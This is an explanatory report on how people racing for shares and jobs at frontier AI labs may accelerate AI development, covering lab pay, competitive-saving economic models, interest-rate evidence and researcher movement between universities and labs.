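# How individual races for AI wealth and jobs speed up frontier AI development

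## What the individual race is and what it is said to cause

The individual race for AI wealth is a competition among people to get shares, salaries or jobs at the leading AI companies before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Those who join the race expect AGI to replace most paid work, and they want to own something, or at least have saved a great deal, by then. The race matters to AI safety because it may bring AGI sooner and lead people to build it less cautiously, even though many of those in the race say they want caution.

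Most of the coveted jobs and shares are at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. In *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, the journalist Sun (2026) counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the three leading labs. Their models write software, answer questions and carry out office tasks. Training one takes staff whom rival labs also want to hire and a vast number of specialised chips.

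### How the labs pay

A frontier lab pays its staff partly in salary and partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares in a company. A stock option lets an employee buy a share years later at roughly today's price, so it is worth whatever the share has gained by then. A restricted stock unit is a promise of the share itself. Both vest, or pass to the employee, in instalments, commonly over four years, and anyone who leaves early loses the unvested part. An employee who wants to resign over a decision can therefore work out how much money they would lose.

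Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay in 2025 averaged $1.5 million per employee, across about 4,000 employees. Employees also received high base salaries, and Calcalist described one round of bonuses worth several million dollars each for some researchers and engineers. OpenAI used to cap employees' and investors' returns at 100 times the initial investment, but Sun notes that it removed the cap in 2025.

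Shares in a private company are hard to sell because they do not trade on a public market. Labs get round this with tender offers, company-run sales in which staff sell some of their shares to investors. Anthropic was preparing one in February 2026 at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). In November, its initial public offering (IPO) valued the company at $1.5 trillion. An employee who had sold everything in February would have missed a roughly fourfold rise in the company's value. Even after the IPO, employees other than the founders could sell only up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*).

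Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, found about 1.8 billion employee options in the company's filing, with an average purchase price of $2.91, plus 1.1 billion other share awards. At the offer price of $83, each option carried a gain of about $80, for a total of $144 billion, and the other awards were worth about $91 billion. Together, these come close to the $232 billion total that Fore gave, or about $44 million per employee.

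The $44 million average overstates what a typical employee holds. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, cited an estimate by the investment firm Hill that 598 employees, excluding founders, held at least $100 million each. Hill also estimated, in a figure Cameron used, that up to 2,800 of about 5,300 employees held more than $10 million, which puts the median employee near $10 million. Much of the spread comes from when people were hired. The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO* gave rough estimates of nine-figure holdings for people who joined in 2023 and $10 million to $35 million for those who joined in the last two years. These ranges are hard to reconcile with Hill's count, because far more than 2,800 people would hold over $10 million if every recent hire did. But earlier hires almost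 certainly hold more, which gives anyone thinking of joining a lab a reason to do it soon. This is also paper wealth, and unsold holdings lost value when the share price fell from $97 to about $88 within days of the IPO.

The best-known number for the industry as a whole comes from Deedy Das, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. In a social media post, Das estimated that around 10,000 people had each passed $20 million, about 240 years of income for the median American household. *The haves and have nots of the AI gold rush* (2026) quotes Das calling this a "back of the envelope AI calculation". The 10,000 include company founders and staff at the chipmaker Nvidia, so the number at frontier labs must be smaller. Das was writing about envy as much as wealth. In The Decoder's *AI made a tiny slice of Silicon Valley filthy rich*, people outside the lucky group wonder whether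 it is too late to join Anthropic or OpenAI, and which stock will rise tenfold next.

### Why some people expect wealth to freeze

Today, people without wealth can acquire some by working. If AI and robots come to do everything an employer would pay for, wages disappear and income goes to whoever owns the machines, companies and land. Owners can reinvest and stay ahead, while people who own nothing have no wages to save, so the wealth ranking at the time labour loses its value becomes more or less permanent. On this view, a share is worth more than its price suggests because it also buys a place in that ranking. Economists can model the resulting behaviour as competitive saving.

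People at the bottom of such a ranking are popularly called the "permanent underclass". Sun traces "underclass" to the 1960s, when Americans began to use it for factory workers whom postwar automation had left behind. The current fear comes largely from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, according to Moneywise's *Viral social media post sparks debate*. The phrase then spread through Silicon Valley, partly as a joke. Sheridan Clayborne, a young man in the start-up scene, seemed serious when he told a San Francisco news site that "this is the last chance to build generational wealth". Tim Higgins quoted the remark in a Wall Street Journal column, which To Vima also carried.

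Sun acknowledges that most economists and AI experts do not expect this scenario. It assumes, among other things, that governments will not intervene. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed in 2021 to tax land and AI company shares heavily, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Sun that whether an underclass forms is "basically a societal choice". Elon Musk has gone further and suggested that abundance may leave money without much purpose, in which case hoarding it would protect nobody. But the race can happen even if the prediction is wrong, as long as enough people act on it.

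### The claim, link by link

The case against the race rests on four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. The first is that personal motives draw people and money to the frontier labs. The second is that the extra people and money make the technology advance faster. The third is that restraint, meaning any choice to slow, delay, limit or stop development for the sake of safety, grows weaker. The fourth is that nobody who dislikes the outcome can fix it alone.

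The race clearly draws some people towards the labs. Fortune (2026) reported that some candidates for jobs at Anthropic spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, which the founder of one coaching company thought sensible when the reward is $200,000 a year in extra salary. Steven Adler, who used to work on OpenAI's safety team, told Sun that people see "not that many opportunities to make money in the future", and that some take the work even though they find it distasteful. But more applicants do not by themselves mean more staff. If ten well-coached candidates compete for a post that the lab would have filled anyway, the race has changed who gets the job and perhaps how good they are at it. Similarly, a person who buys existing shares from another investor gives the company no money. People also have motives besides fear for their own future. Qureshi, introducing a June 2026 interview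 with Sun, lists that fear alongside optimism about what AI will do for humanity and a belief that the technology is coming regardless. A researcher with all three motives might have joined for half the pay. Great wealth can also lead people to leave the labs, and some of the newly rich whom Das describes have moved to New York "to live life".

The effect of people and money on the speed of AI development is harder to observe. In the same interview, Sun calls talent "incredibly scarce" and points to the salaries as proof. High pay suggests that labs think another good researcher is worth millions to them. But a researcher who moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic leaves a gap behind, so the net effect on the field's progress could be close to zero. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so if the supply of chips is fixed, additional researchers may mostly make everyone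 wait longer to run them.

Both money and reputation could weaken restraint. An employee whose savings consist of lab shares stands to lose money if a delay hurts the company. Sun argues that "doomer", the local insult for people who want to slow AI down, steers impressionable young people away from careful work. But wealth can also support restraint. Someone with $10 million in the bank can afford to quit on principle or say unpopular things at work. Anthropic's staff have committed billions of dollars to nonprofits, including many that try to prevent AI catastrophes, so the money that draws people to a lab may later pay for efforts to restrain it.

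Even if all of this is true, a worried individual may not be able to undo their share of the harm by stepping aside, because someone else may take the job or supply the money they decline. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the entire economy, take this idea of replaceability to the extreme. They believe automation is coming whatever they do, and that they can only choose whether to "hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or leave the job to somebody else. Somebody who believes this has little reason to turn down a job on grounds of safety.

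Economists have two terms for what may be happening, and a seated concert illustrates both. Someone near the front stands up to see better and blocks the view of the person behind. The lost view is an externality, a harm or benefit that a choice brings to people other than the chooser. The person behind then stands, and so does the next row, until everyone is standing, with sore legs and no better view than before. They would all prefer that everyone sat, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage. This is a collective action problem, in which each person does best by acting one way, but all would be better off if none did.

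If the individual race is like standing up at a concert, a researcher who declines a lab job out of caution gives up a fortune and changes very little. But the two may differ. Unlike standing at a concert, AI research produces things people want, perhaps including cures for diseases, and some of those who stay out of the race will benefit from them. Some researchers may also be hard to replace. Qureshi, summarizing the interview, stresses that few people have the technical ability to build frontier AI, so their personal beliefs can influence very large decisions. And people who can't fix a problem alone may still be able to fix it together, as lab employees tried to do with a petition in July 2026.

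The effects may also strengthen the motive. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old start-up founder whom Sun interviewed, thinks it is only a matter of time before some new model "eats all software" and leaves no room for new software companies. To people who think like this, each stronger model makes the deadline seem closer and gives them more reason to hurry, which may in turn speed up the next model. News of other people's fortunes probably adds to the urgency, since it shows how much money latecomers have missed. The cycle could also weaken, because people who decide they are already too late may stop trying, and a lab whose models do more of its research may want fewer new staff, however many apply.

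### Other races, and siding with an AI

Discussions of an "AI race" usually concern firms or states. Firms compete for customers and revenue, and in the extreme case for what Sun calls "a market valuation the size of the economy". States compete for military and economic advantage. In the individual race, people compete for personal wealth or a secure job. These races affect one another, since two labs that bid for the same researcher raise the pay that attracts the next applicant. But one race can end while another continues. If a single lab had a monopoly on frontier AI, the firms' race would be over, but people would still compete for that lab's shares. If every lab paid modest salaries and no equity, the labs could still compete for customers. So a treaty between governments might not affect competition for shares, and a reform of lab pay would do little about rivalry between governments.

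Joining the individual race is also different from siding with an AI that one expects to win. Sun has met a few influential people in the field who seem not to care whether humans stay in charge, or to prefer that they don't. One of them asked, "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", meaning humans. Sun does not think this belief is common inside the labs. People who collect lab shares want something close to the opposite, because a share is a claim that human courts enforce, in an economy where people still own things. An AI that had taken control might see no reason to honour it. Those who buy shares while taking the warnings of catastrophe seriously are betting on the futures in which the catastrophe does not happen.

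## Why expecting AGI makes people compete for wealth now

Saving for a time when AGI has ended paid work becomes competitive if the machines' earnings go mostly to whoever is richest when AGI arrives, because each person's wealth relative to everyone else's then matters. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Caleb Maresca (2025) worked out how this competition would affect saving and interest rates.

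### A model of competitive saving

Maresca, an economist at New York University, starts from a textbook model of economic growth. Households earn wages, spend part of their income and save the rest as capital, such as factories and computers, or as bonds, which here are loans to other households. Maresca assumes that nobody knows when AGI will arrive but everyone agrees on how likely it is in each year. When it arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI takes over all human work. The total amount of labour stays the same, but firms now pay whoever controls the AI workers for it.

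Each household's share of the AI labour depends on how rich it is, relative to the average, on the day AGI arrives:

$$l_i = \frac{(k_i/K)^{\lambda}}{\int_0^1 (k_j/K)^{\lambda}\,dj}$$

Here $k_i$ is the household's own capital and $K$ is the average. The denominator makes the shares add up. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how strongly wealth affects a household's share of AI labour. If λ is 0, wealth has no effect, and each household gets AI labour that exactly replaces the wages it has lost. A household 10% richer than the rest gets 10% more AI labour if λ is 1, 21% more if λ is 2, and 46% more if λ is 4. At very high values of λ, the richest households get almost all the AI labour. Maresca leaves open whether the rich get their larger share through markets or through politics.

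This makes saving more attractive, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose every household has $250,000 in capital and earns $50,000 a year in wages, and λ is 1. One household saves an extra $25,000, which gives it 10% more capital than the others. If AGI then arrives, that household's AI workers bring in $55,000 a year, while every other household's bring in $50,000. The extra $5,000 a year grows with the economy and is in addition to the ordinary return on the $25,000.

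Maresca calls the expected value of this bonus the strategic premium. For one more unit of capital, it is roughly

$$p \times \frac{\lambda}{k} \times \text{(the value today of all future AI wages)}$$

where $p$ is the chance that AGI arrives next year. The fraction λ/k is the amount by which one more unit of capital raises the household's share. So the premium is larger when people think AGI is close and when wealth counts for more. It is smaller when everyone is already rich, because an extra dollar then makes less difference to anyone's share.

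But the other households can make the same calculation. If they all save an extra $25,000, everyone has $275,000, the average rises too, and each household's AI workers bring in $50,000 again. Each household has given up $25,000 of spending without getting ahead of the others. Getting ahead is a positional gain, meaning that it depends on having more than others, so it cancels out when everyone pursues it. The households do keep the ordinary return on the extra capital, which is not positional. But none of them can safely stop racing, because a household that stayed at $250,000 while the rest went to $275,000 would get AI labour worth only about $45,500 a year. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a collective action problem like the one at the concert.

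### What happens to interest rates and saving

In the model, a household's share of AI labour depends on how much capital it holds, not on its bonds. A household that lends money therefore helps the borrower get ahead, and it wants compensation for that. If the interest rate did not rise, every household would try to borrow without limit to buy capital. Because the households are identical, none of them lends to another, and the interest rate is the one at which nobody wants to lend or borrow.

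Maresca ran the model with two forecasts of when AGI will arrive. One came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, and the other from the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose users thought an early arrival more likely. These are the interest rates in the first year:

| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
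| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

When wealth counts (λ = 1), the one-year rate is more than three times as high as when it doesn't (λ = 0) on Cotra's forecast, and more than five times as high on the Metaculus forecast. Most of the effect comes from wealth counting at all, since raising λ from 2 to 4 adds less than one percentage point to the rate on either forecast. The result therefore does not depend on a few people taking everything.

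Saving changes even more. With λ at 0, households expect to be rich soon and see little reason to save. They spend more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years, running down their capital. With λ at 1, they start by saving about 80% of output. Maresca admits that this is extreme and expects real people to respond less strongly. People have rent to pay, and many do not expect AGI soon or have not thought about it, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

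### Why the model cannot show that the race speeds up AI

Every household in the model has the same wealth and beliefs, so none can get ahead of the others. In reality, most people are not competing for wealth in anticipation of AGI. Someone who starts early can gain rank at the expense of those who do not try or cannot afford to, and the gains cancel out only among those who compete. Competing is therefore more tempting for an individual than it is in the model.

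Maresca also treats all capital alike, so a share in a bakery chain is as good a claim on AI labour as a share in Anthropic. People in the individual race clearly don't see it that way. Maresca and a colleague point out in their Effective Altruism Forum summary, *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, that hardly anyone could invest in AI labs except through a venture fund, a job at the lab or hard-to-find secondary shares. This may be why a race for wealth turned into a race for jobs, although Anthropic's IPO has since made it easier to own part of the company without working there.

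Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, gives a different reason to want AI shares in particular. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, had AI agents write all of the paper except the preface. In its model, investors buy AI stocks as insurance, because the stocks pay off in the same future in which AI leaves these investors with less to spend. They would also buy shares in private AI companies but can't, so they pay extra for public ones. People who buy shares as insurance don't need to get ahead of anyone, but from outside it is hard to tell this motive from a desire to get ahead, since both lead people to buy the same shares.

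The model's biggest gap as evidence that the race hastens AGI is that households can't affect when AGI arrives. Maresca sets the yearly odds from outside the model, so even if every household doubled its savings, AGI would arrive no sooner. The model can therefore explain why people race but can't show that racing brings AGI closer. A commenter on the forum summary objected that savings pay for data centres, which bring AGI sooner. Maresca agreed that there is "definitely an endogenous link between investment and AI timelines" and that the model misses it.

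Adding that link would mean making the yearly chance of AGI depend on spending on AI research and chips, and separating savings that reach the labs from savings that go into houses or bakeries. It would also require estimating how far an extra billion dollars moves the date, then comparing the arrival dates with λ at 0 and λ at 1. The effect might reinforce itself, since money that brings AGI closer also raises $p$, which makes saving even more valuable. It might also be tiny if the labs already have as much money as they can use.

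The commenter did not think a speed-up would be bad, because if heavy saving brings AGI sooner, people get its benefits sooner and the saving is not self-defeating after all. Maresca replied that the paper was mainly about interest rates and made no strong claims about welfare. People who want restraint disagree with the commenter because of the risk, but AGI never causes a catastrophe in this model, so getting it earlier can only look good. To find out whether the race makes development less careful, the model would also need to include a choice between building AGI quickly and building it safely.

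### Whether positions will lock in

The strategic premium exists only if λ is above zero, meaning that wealth held before AGI determines who gets the income afterwards. For most people this would matter only if wages fell a long way. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below what a person needs to live on in the next 20 years, and a two-in-three chance in the next 100. When more workers share the same tools and land, each extra worker adds less and earns less, and AGI could add workers much faster than anyone can build infrastructure such as railways. Better technology may outweigh this effect for many years. But Barnett expects innovation to slow eventually as it nears physical limits, after which AIs could push up the price of land and energy until a human's wages no longer buy enough food. Humans might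 still have a comparative advantage in some tasks, but that guarantees only that they can do useful work, not that it pays enough to live on.

Wages could also survive. In the model of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income near full automation depends on the amount of work that still needs humans, multiplied by a measure of how productive the rest of the economy makes that work. Labour income collapses only if the work disappears faster than its productivity grows. If the amount of human work halves in ten years but the remaining work pays three times as much, total labour income rises by half.

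If wages do collapse, the strongest case for lock-in comes from *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They argue that in the past, accumulating capital reduced the returns on it. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so as hammers pile up, their returns fall and wages rise. But robots can use the extra hammers, so once they replace workers, capital can keep growing without making labour scarce. Capital's share of income, which has been between 20% and 40% in developed countries, would then go to 100%. Ownership is already much more concentrated than income. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no stocks in 2022.

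Trammell and Patel more or less advise readers to join the individual race for AI wealth. They tell those who care about their place in the future distribution to accumulate capital as early as possible, take unusually large risks, and "Get into (or start) those private firms with the AI intangibles", where "intangibles" means valuable technology and know-how.

It is less clear how rigid the wealth ranking would be. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers, so everyone's capital will grow at the same rate and nobody will overtake anyone else. Trammell and Patel expect the gaps to widen, because the rich can invest in private companies that are closed to others, and because some people save more. Patient savers could still move up, but slowly. If capital earns 20% a year, someone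 who saves 90% of that income would need about 135 years to catch up with someone who started ten times richer and saves 80%.

Lock-in requires governments to leave the winners alone, humans to stay in control of capital, and property rights to last. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out the last two conditions in *Dos Capital*, a review of the essay. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should get easier in one way, since a society that no longer needs human work does not have to let people keep large rewards for it. But capital can move abroad, and higher returns let it move faster. Suppose an investor starts with equal amounts at home and abroad, then sends all new investment abroad. If capital earns 5% a year, the investor will have twice as much abroad as at home in around a decade. At 100% a year, this takes one year. Taxing capital heavily would therefore require countries to cooperate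 just when each has the most to gain from attracting robot factories.

Redistribution is already a political issue. In May 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for new taxes on wealth and data centres and cited Silicon Valley's own talk of a "permanent underclass", according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). The form of redistribution matters as well as the amount. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* explains that the main proposals differ in how much control they give citizens over the capital. A share of the machines that people could keep would probably calm them more than a monthly payment that a later government could cancel.

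Property might not survive either. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, doubts that the property law of 2025 would still hold in a world with AI this powerful. Better Than Random's *Let them eat Nvidia chips* quotes him making this point in a reply to Trammell and Patel. If a new regime saw rich people as rivals and took their assets, λ could even be negative, and large savings would be dangerous. Musk has raised the idea that money will stop mattering, which *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calls "most likely completely incorrect", on the grounds that when human effort loses its value, factories, data centres and the money to buy them become more important.

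Lock-in would not necessarily mean poverty. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a forum post from July 2026, objects to an optimistic scenario in which wealth from before AGI becomes permanent rights over resources in space. Even the underclass in that scenario is rich by 2026 standards. Someone who expects this future gains only rank by racing for wealth, whereas someone who expects wages to vanish and governments to do nothing is trying to avoid destitution. A modest amount of capital might be enough for that because it would grow so fast.

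Permanent lock-in seems to be a real possibility that governments could prevent, and there is no good way to estimate its probability. But an engineer who thinks the chance is one in five may still take a job at an AI lab because of that risk, since the money would also be useful in most other futures.

### What bond markets suggest

If many people expected AGI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should be higher, whether those people were hopeful or fearful. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) made this argument before Maresca did, without assuming that people compete for rank. People like to spread their spending evenly over time, so if they expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they have no reason to save. In either case, borrowers should have to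 offer more interest to persuade them to save.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, and surveys of inflation forecasts from 89 countries. When real rates were high, growth over the next 10 to 20 years tended to be high too. None of these countries has ever grown at close to 30% a year, so the data can't show how investors would react if they expected such growth. In an earlier version of the argument, Chow and colleagues concluded from low long-term rates that either AGI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

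Rates have risen since, but not by much. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 31, 2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the normal historical range. Maresca's model gives more than 12% with competition and at least 5.66% without it. Some of the rise may also be unrelated to rank. Halperin thinks AI companies are probably already pushing rates up by borrowing to build data centres, with Meta alone issuing a bond of about $27 billion.

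News about AI seems to push interest rates down, if anything. Andrews and Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that long-term US bond yields tended to fall around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, which covers 43 release days since January 2023, the asset manager PIMCO reports that a market measure of future real rates rose by about one percentage point over the whole period but fell by a total of about one point on the release days. One explanation PIMCO offers is that workers worried about their jobs put more money into safe assets.

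Maresca has since built a model with a similar result. The safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even as economic growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Households differ in this version, and those who live on wages and can't buy risky assets save desperately in safe ones, which drives the safe rate down, as Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* explains. Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". That range is very wide, so a low interest rate can't rule out a race for wealth.

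Interest rates are also a weak guide because people who expect AGI might save more for it, which would push rates down. If AI brings new things worth buying, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, a dollar could be worth more to them after AGI than before. *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* raises this objection. One reply is that low rates are still evidence that most investors do not expect AGI soon, even if nobody can read their beliefs directly off those rates.

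Saving is a better test than interest rates because Chow and colleagues expect people to save less as AGI approaches, while in both of Maresca's models, at least some people save more. No large economy saves close to 80% of its output, so whole countries are not racing as the 2025 model describes. But a race among a few tens of thousands of engineers and investors would barely show up in national figures. Halperin contrasts the calm bond market with people in San Francisco who are betting tens of billions of dollars and their careers that a new industrial revolution is close.

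## Whether more researchers at the labs mean faster progress

People who join a frontier lab to get rich before AGI add to its workforce. Whether this speeds up research depends on how many of them come from outside the frontier labs, and on how much more a lab can do with extra people but the same number of chips.

### Who leaves the universities

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of researchers' moves. It links published papers to US Census employment records and follows 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means every employer outside higher education, so it includes people who analyse scans for a hospital as well as people who train models at Google.

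Pay rose fastest at the top of industry. In 2015 dollars, an industry researcher at the 99th percentile of pay earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021. The equivalent figure in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew from about $294,000 to $1.5 million a year, and it would be larger if the records included unexercised stock options. Average university pay for AI researchers fell by 22% after inflation, probably in part because the field had taken on many doctoral students and part-time teachers.

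Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left for industry with similar researchers who switched universities, to find out how a move changes someone's work. Both groups had been willing to change jobs, so this is fairer than a comparison with people who stayed put. Three years after the move, those in industry wrote nearly two-thirds fewer papers than expected from the comparison, and obtained more than six times as many patents. They also earned 63% more.

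Patents are a poor guide to whether these moves made frontier AI advance faster. Companies patent inventions to stop others from using them, and a patented invention may have little to do with frontier AI, such as a new way to place advertisements. A lab that finds a better way to train models may prefer to keep it secret. Companies also have patent lawyers, so a researcher could patent more after a move while doing much the same work. The sixfold rise is also from a low base, since the chance that a researcher patents anything in a given year rose by only six percentage points. The fall in papers is just as ambiguous, because an unpublished discovery can still be used in the next model.

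The Census data stop in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Later counts are rougher but suggest that the flow has grown. The Atlantic found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to the Chinese outlet 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that departures rose sharply in 2026, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The labs also take an unusually large share of the best young researchers. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, cites a model based on almost seven million papers, in which a highly cited researcher five years into a career was 100 times more likely to leave for industry within a year than one with average citations ten years in.

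### How much of this is about money

Pay is only one reason researchers move to AI labs. If a researcher would have moved for the computing power alone, the race for wealth and jobs did not add that person to the lab.

AI researchers were leaving universities for companies long before anyone in Silicon Valley worried about a permanent underclass. The share of university AI researchers who left each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, moves to large firms more than 20 years old rose by 46% after 2017, while moves to other firms did not rise. Google researchers had just published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which keeps improving as it gets more data and computing power. Akcigit and colleagues think that big firms attracted young researchers because they had plenty of both. But these firms also paid well, so the timing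 doesn't show whether researchers moved for the resources or the pay. Part of the rise may also only reflect Google's age, since it turned 20 in 2018 and then counted as one of the older firms.

Researchers often mention computing power as a reason for joining AI companies. Academic labs built about 65% of large machine-learning models on their own in the early 2010s, but fewer than 10% in the 2020s, according to 爱范儿. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, said safety research on frontier models needed data, computers and a budget that she could get there. Gonzalez expects that most colleagues now at the companies on academic leave will stay. He says anyone who has had a company's resources would find it very hard to go back to supervising students with hardly any equipment.

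Some people end up in industry because no university offered them a job. In 2022, Inside Higher Ed covered a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington. The report found that AI experts were still interested in academic careers, but universities had not hired enough of them to keep up with student demand.

Researchers do give up some money for things they value. Sanders and Schneier cite studies in which researchers accept salaries about 20% lower for industry jobs that let them publish than for comparable jobs that don't. But 20% of a salary is small next to the sums people have made from lab shares, and recent recruits may have different motives from the professors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned staff that more and more people are joining for the money instead of the mission, according to another Chinese outlet, 新智元,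 in *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). If he is right, the race now explains more of the hiring than it did in the years the Census data cover, though no one knows how much more.

### New researchers and transfers between labs

Most of the moves that make headlines are between labs, so they add nobody to frontier research. In the summer of 2026, Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's eight inventors, left Google for OpenAI. John Jumper, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on predicting the shapes of proteins, left Google for Anthropic. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) also covers Lilian Weng, who left the start-up Thinking Machines and was reportedly back at OpenAI within days.

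A researcher's move between labs can still change the speed of research. Researchers may get more done at a lab with more chips or better-matched colleagues, and they may bring know-how the new lab lacked. They also leave behind unfinished projects and teams that have to reorganise. Nobody has measured whether the gains outweigh the losses, and zero is a sensible first guess for the net effect.

The race adds labour only when it draws in people who would otherwise have done something else. University researchers are a small source. Akcigit and colleagues count about 18,000 AI researchers in industry between 2011 and 2021. If these made up 68% of the total, there were roughly 8,500 in universities, and if 3.4% of those left each year, fewer than 300 a year were spread across all of industry. The true number is higher, because the records miss people who never published. But *The Economics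 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that total staff at the frontier labs grew two- to threefold each year between 2023 and 2025, so most of the new staff must have come from elsewhere.

Many recruits came straight from their studies. The share of new AI doctorates going into industry rose from 40.9% in 2011 to 70.7% in 2022. Others left good jobs at technology companies. According to 新智元, Anthropic's recent recruits include Microsoft's former head of AI platforms, Meta's former head of data-centre construction and the chief technology officers of at least six start-ups worth over a billion dollars. Total headcount is a crude measure of research labour, because a person who builds data centres may speed up AI a good deal without doing any research, while an economist who studies growth, such as Anthropic's recent hire Chad Jones, may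 not speed it up at all.

A company can also add to frontier research by reassigning people it already employs. Google, which built the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, has reassigned most of the system's original authors over the past year. Before Jumper left, Google had moved him and a colleague, Jonas Adler, to a team working on AI's ability to write code. This shifted some effort from proteins to the skill that the labs most want for automating their own work, though Google says that its science team has only widened its scope.

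Longer hours would have the same effect as more people. Somebody who thinks the chance to get rich will soon disappear may work 60 hours a week instead of 50, which is 20% more time, although tired people waste some of it. This change would not show up in the Census records, which contain no hours, or in the usual estimates of lab staff, which count heads. Overwork can also lead staff to leave. Weng said that being a co-founder had taken a toll on her health.

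By hiring professors today, the labs may reduce the supply of researchers they can hire later. Professors who leave universities stop training doctoral students, some of whom the labs would have hired, and they publish less, so other researchers have less to build on. Some professors interviewed in Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) feared for the next generation of researchers, while others saw universities as a thriving part of a booming job market. If the pessimists are right, the race speeds up research now and slows it down in perhaps five or ten years, which would be too late to delay AGI if it arrives before then.

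### What researchers can do without more chips

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with two inputs. One is the number of researchers, $L$. The other is research compute, $K$, which is the computing power that a lab uses for experiments. With equal weights, the formula for research output is

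$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers can replace compute. When σ is zero, they can't replace it at all, just as a second driver without a second taxi can't carry extra passengers. When σ is well above 1, good researchers can make up for scarce chips, for instance by designing smaller experiments or dropping bad ideas before testing them.

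Research output then determines how fast the lab's algorithms improve:

$$\text{improvement per year} = \theta \, A^{\phi} \, F^{\,d}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of the existing algorithms, meaning how capable a model the lab can get from a given amount of computing power, and θ is a constant. The exponent $d$ allows for duplicated effort. If two teams test the same idea, the second adds little, so doubling research output less than doubles the rate of improvement. With $d$ at 0.5, for example, doubling research output speeds up improvement by only 41%. The exponent φ (phi) allows for the effect of past discoveries on new ones. When φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more work than the last, because researchers have already found the easy improvements. A single round of hiring then raises the growth rate only temporarily, but it still brings discoveries forward, which is bad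 for anyone worried about how soon AGI arrives.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how labs responded to prices. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. Labs should have bought much more compute per employee if they can easily substitute compute for employees, and only slightly more if they can't. When wages double relative to the price of compute, a lab uses six times as much compute per employee if σ is 2.58, but only 7% more if σ is 0.1.

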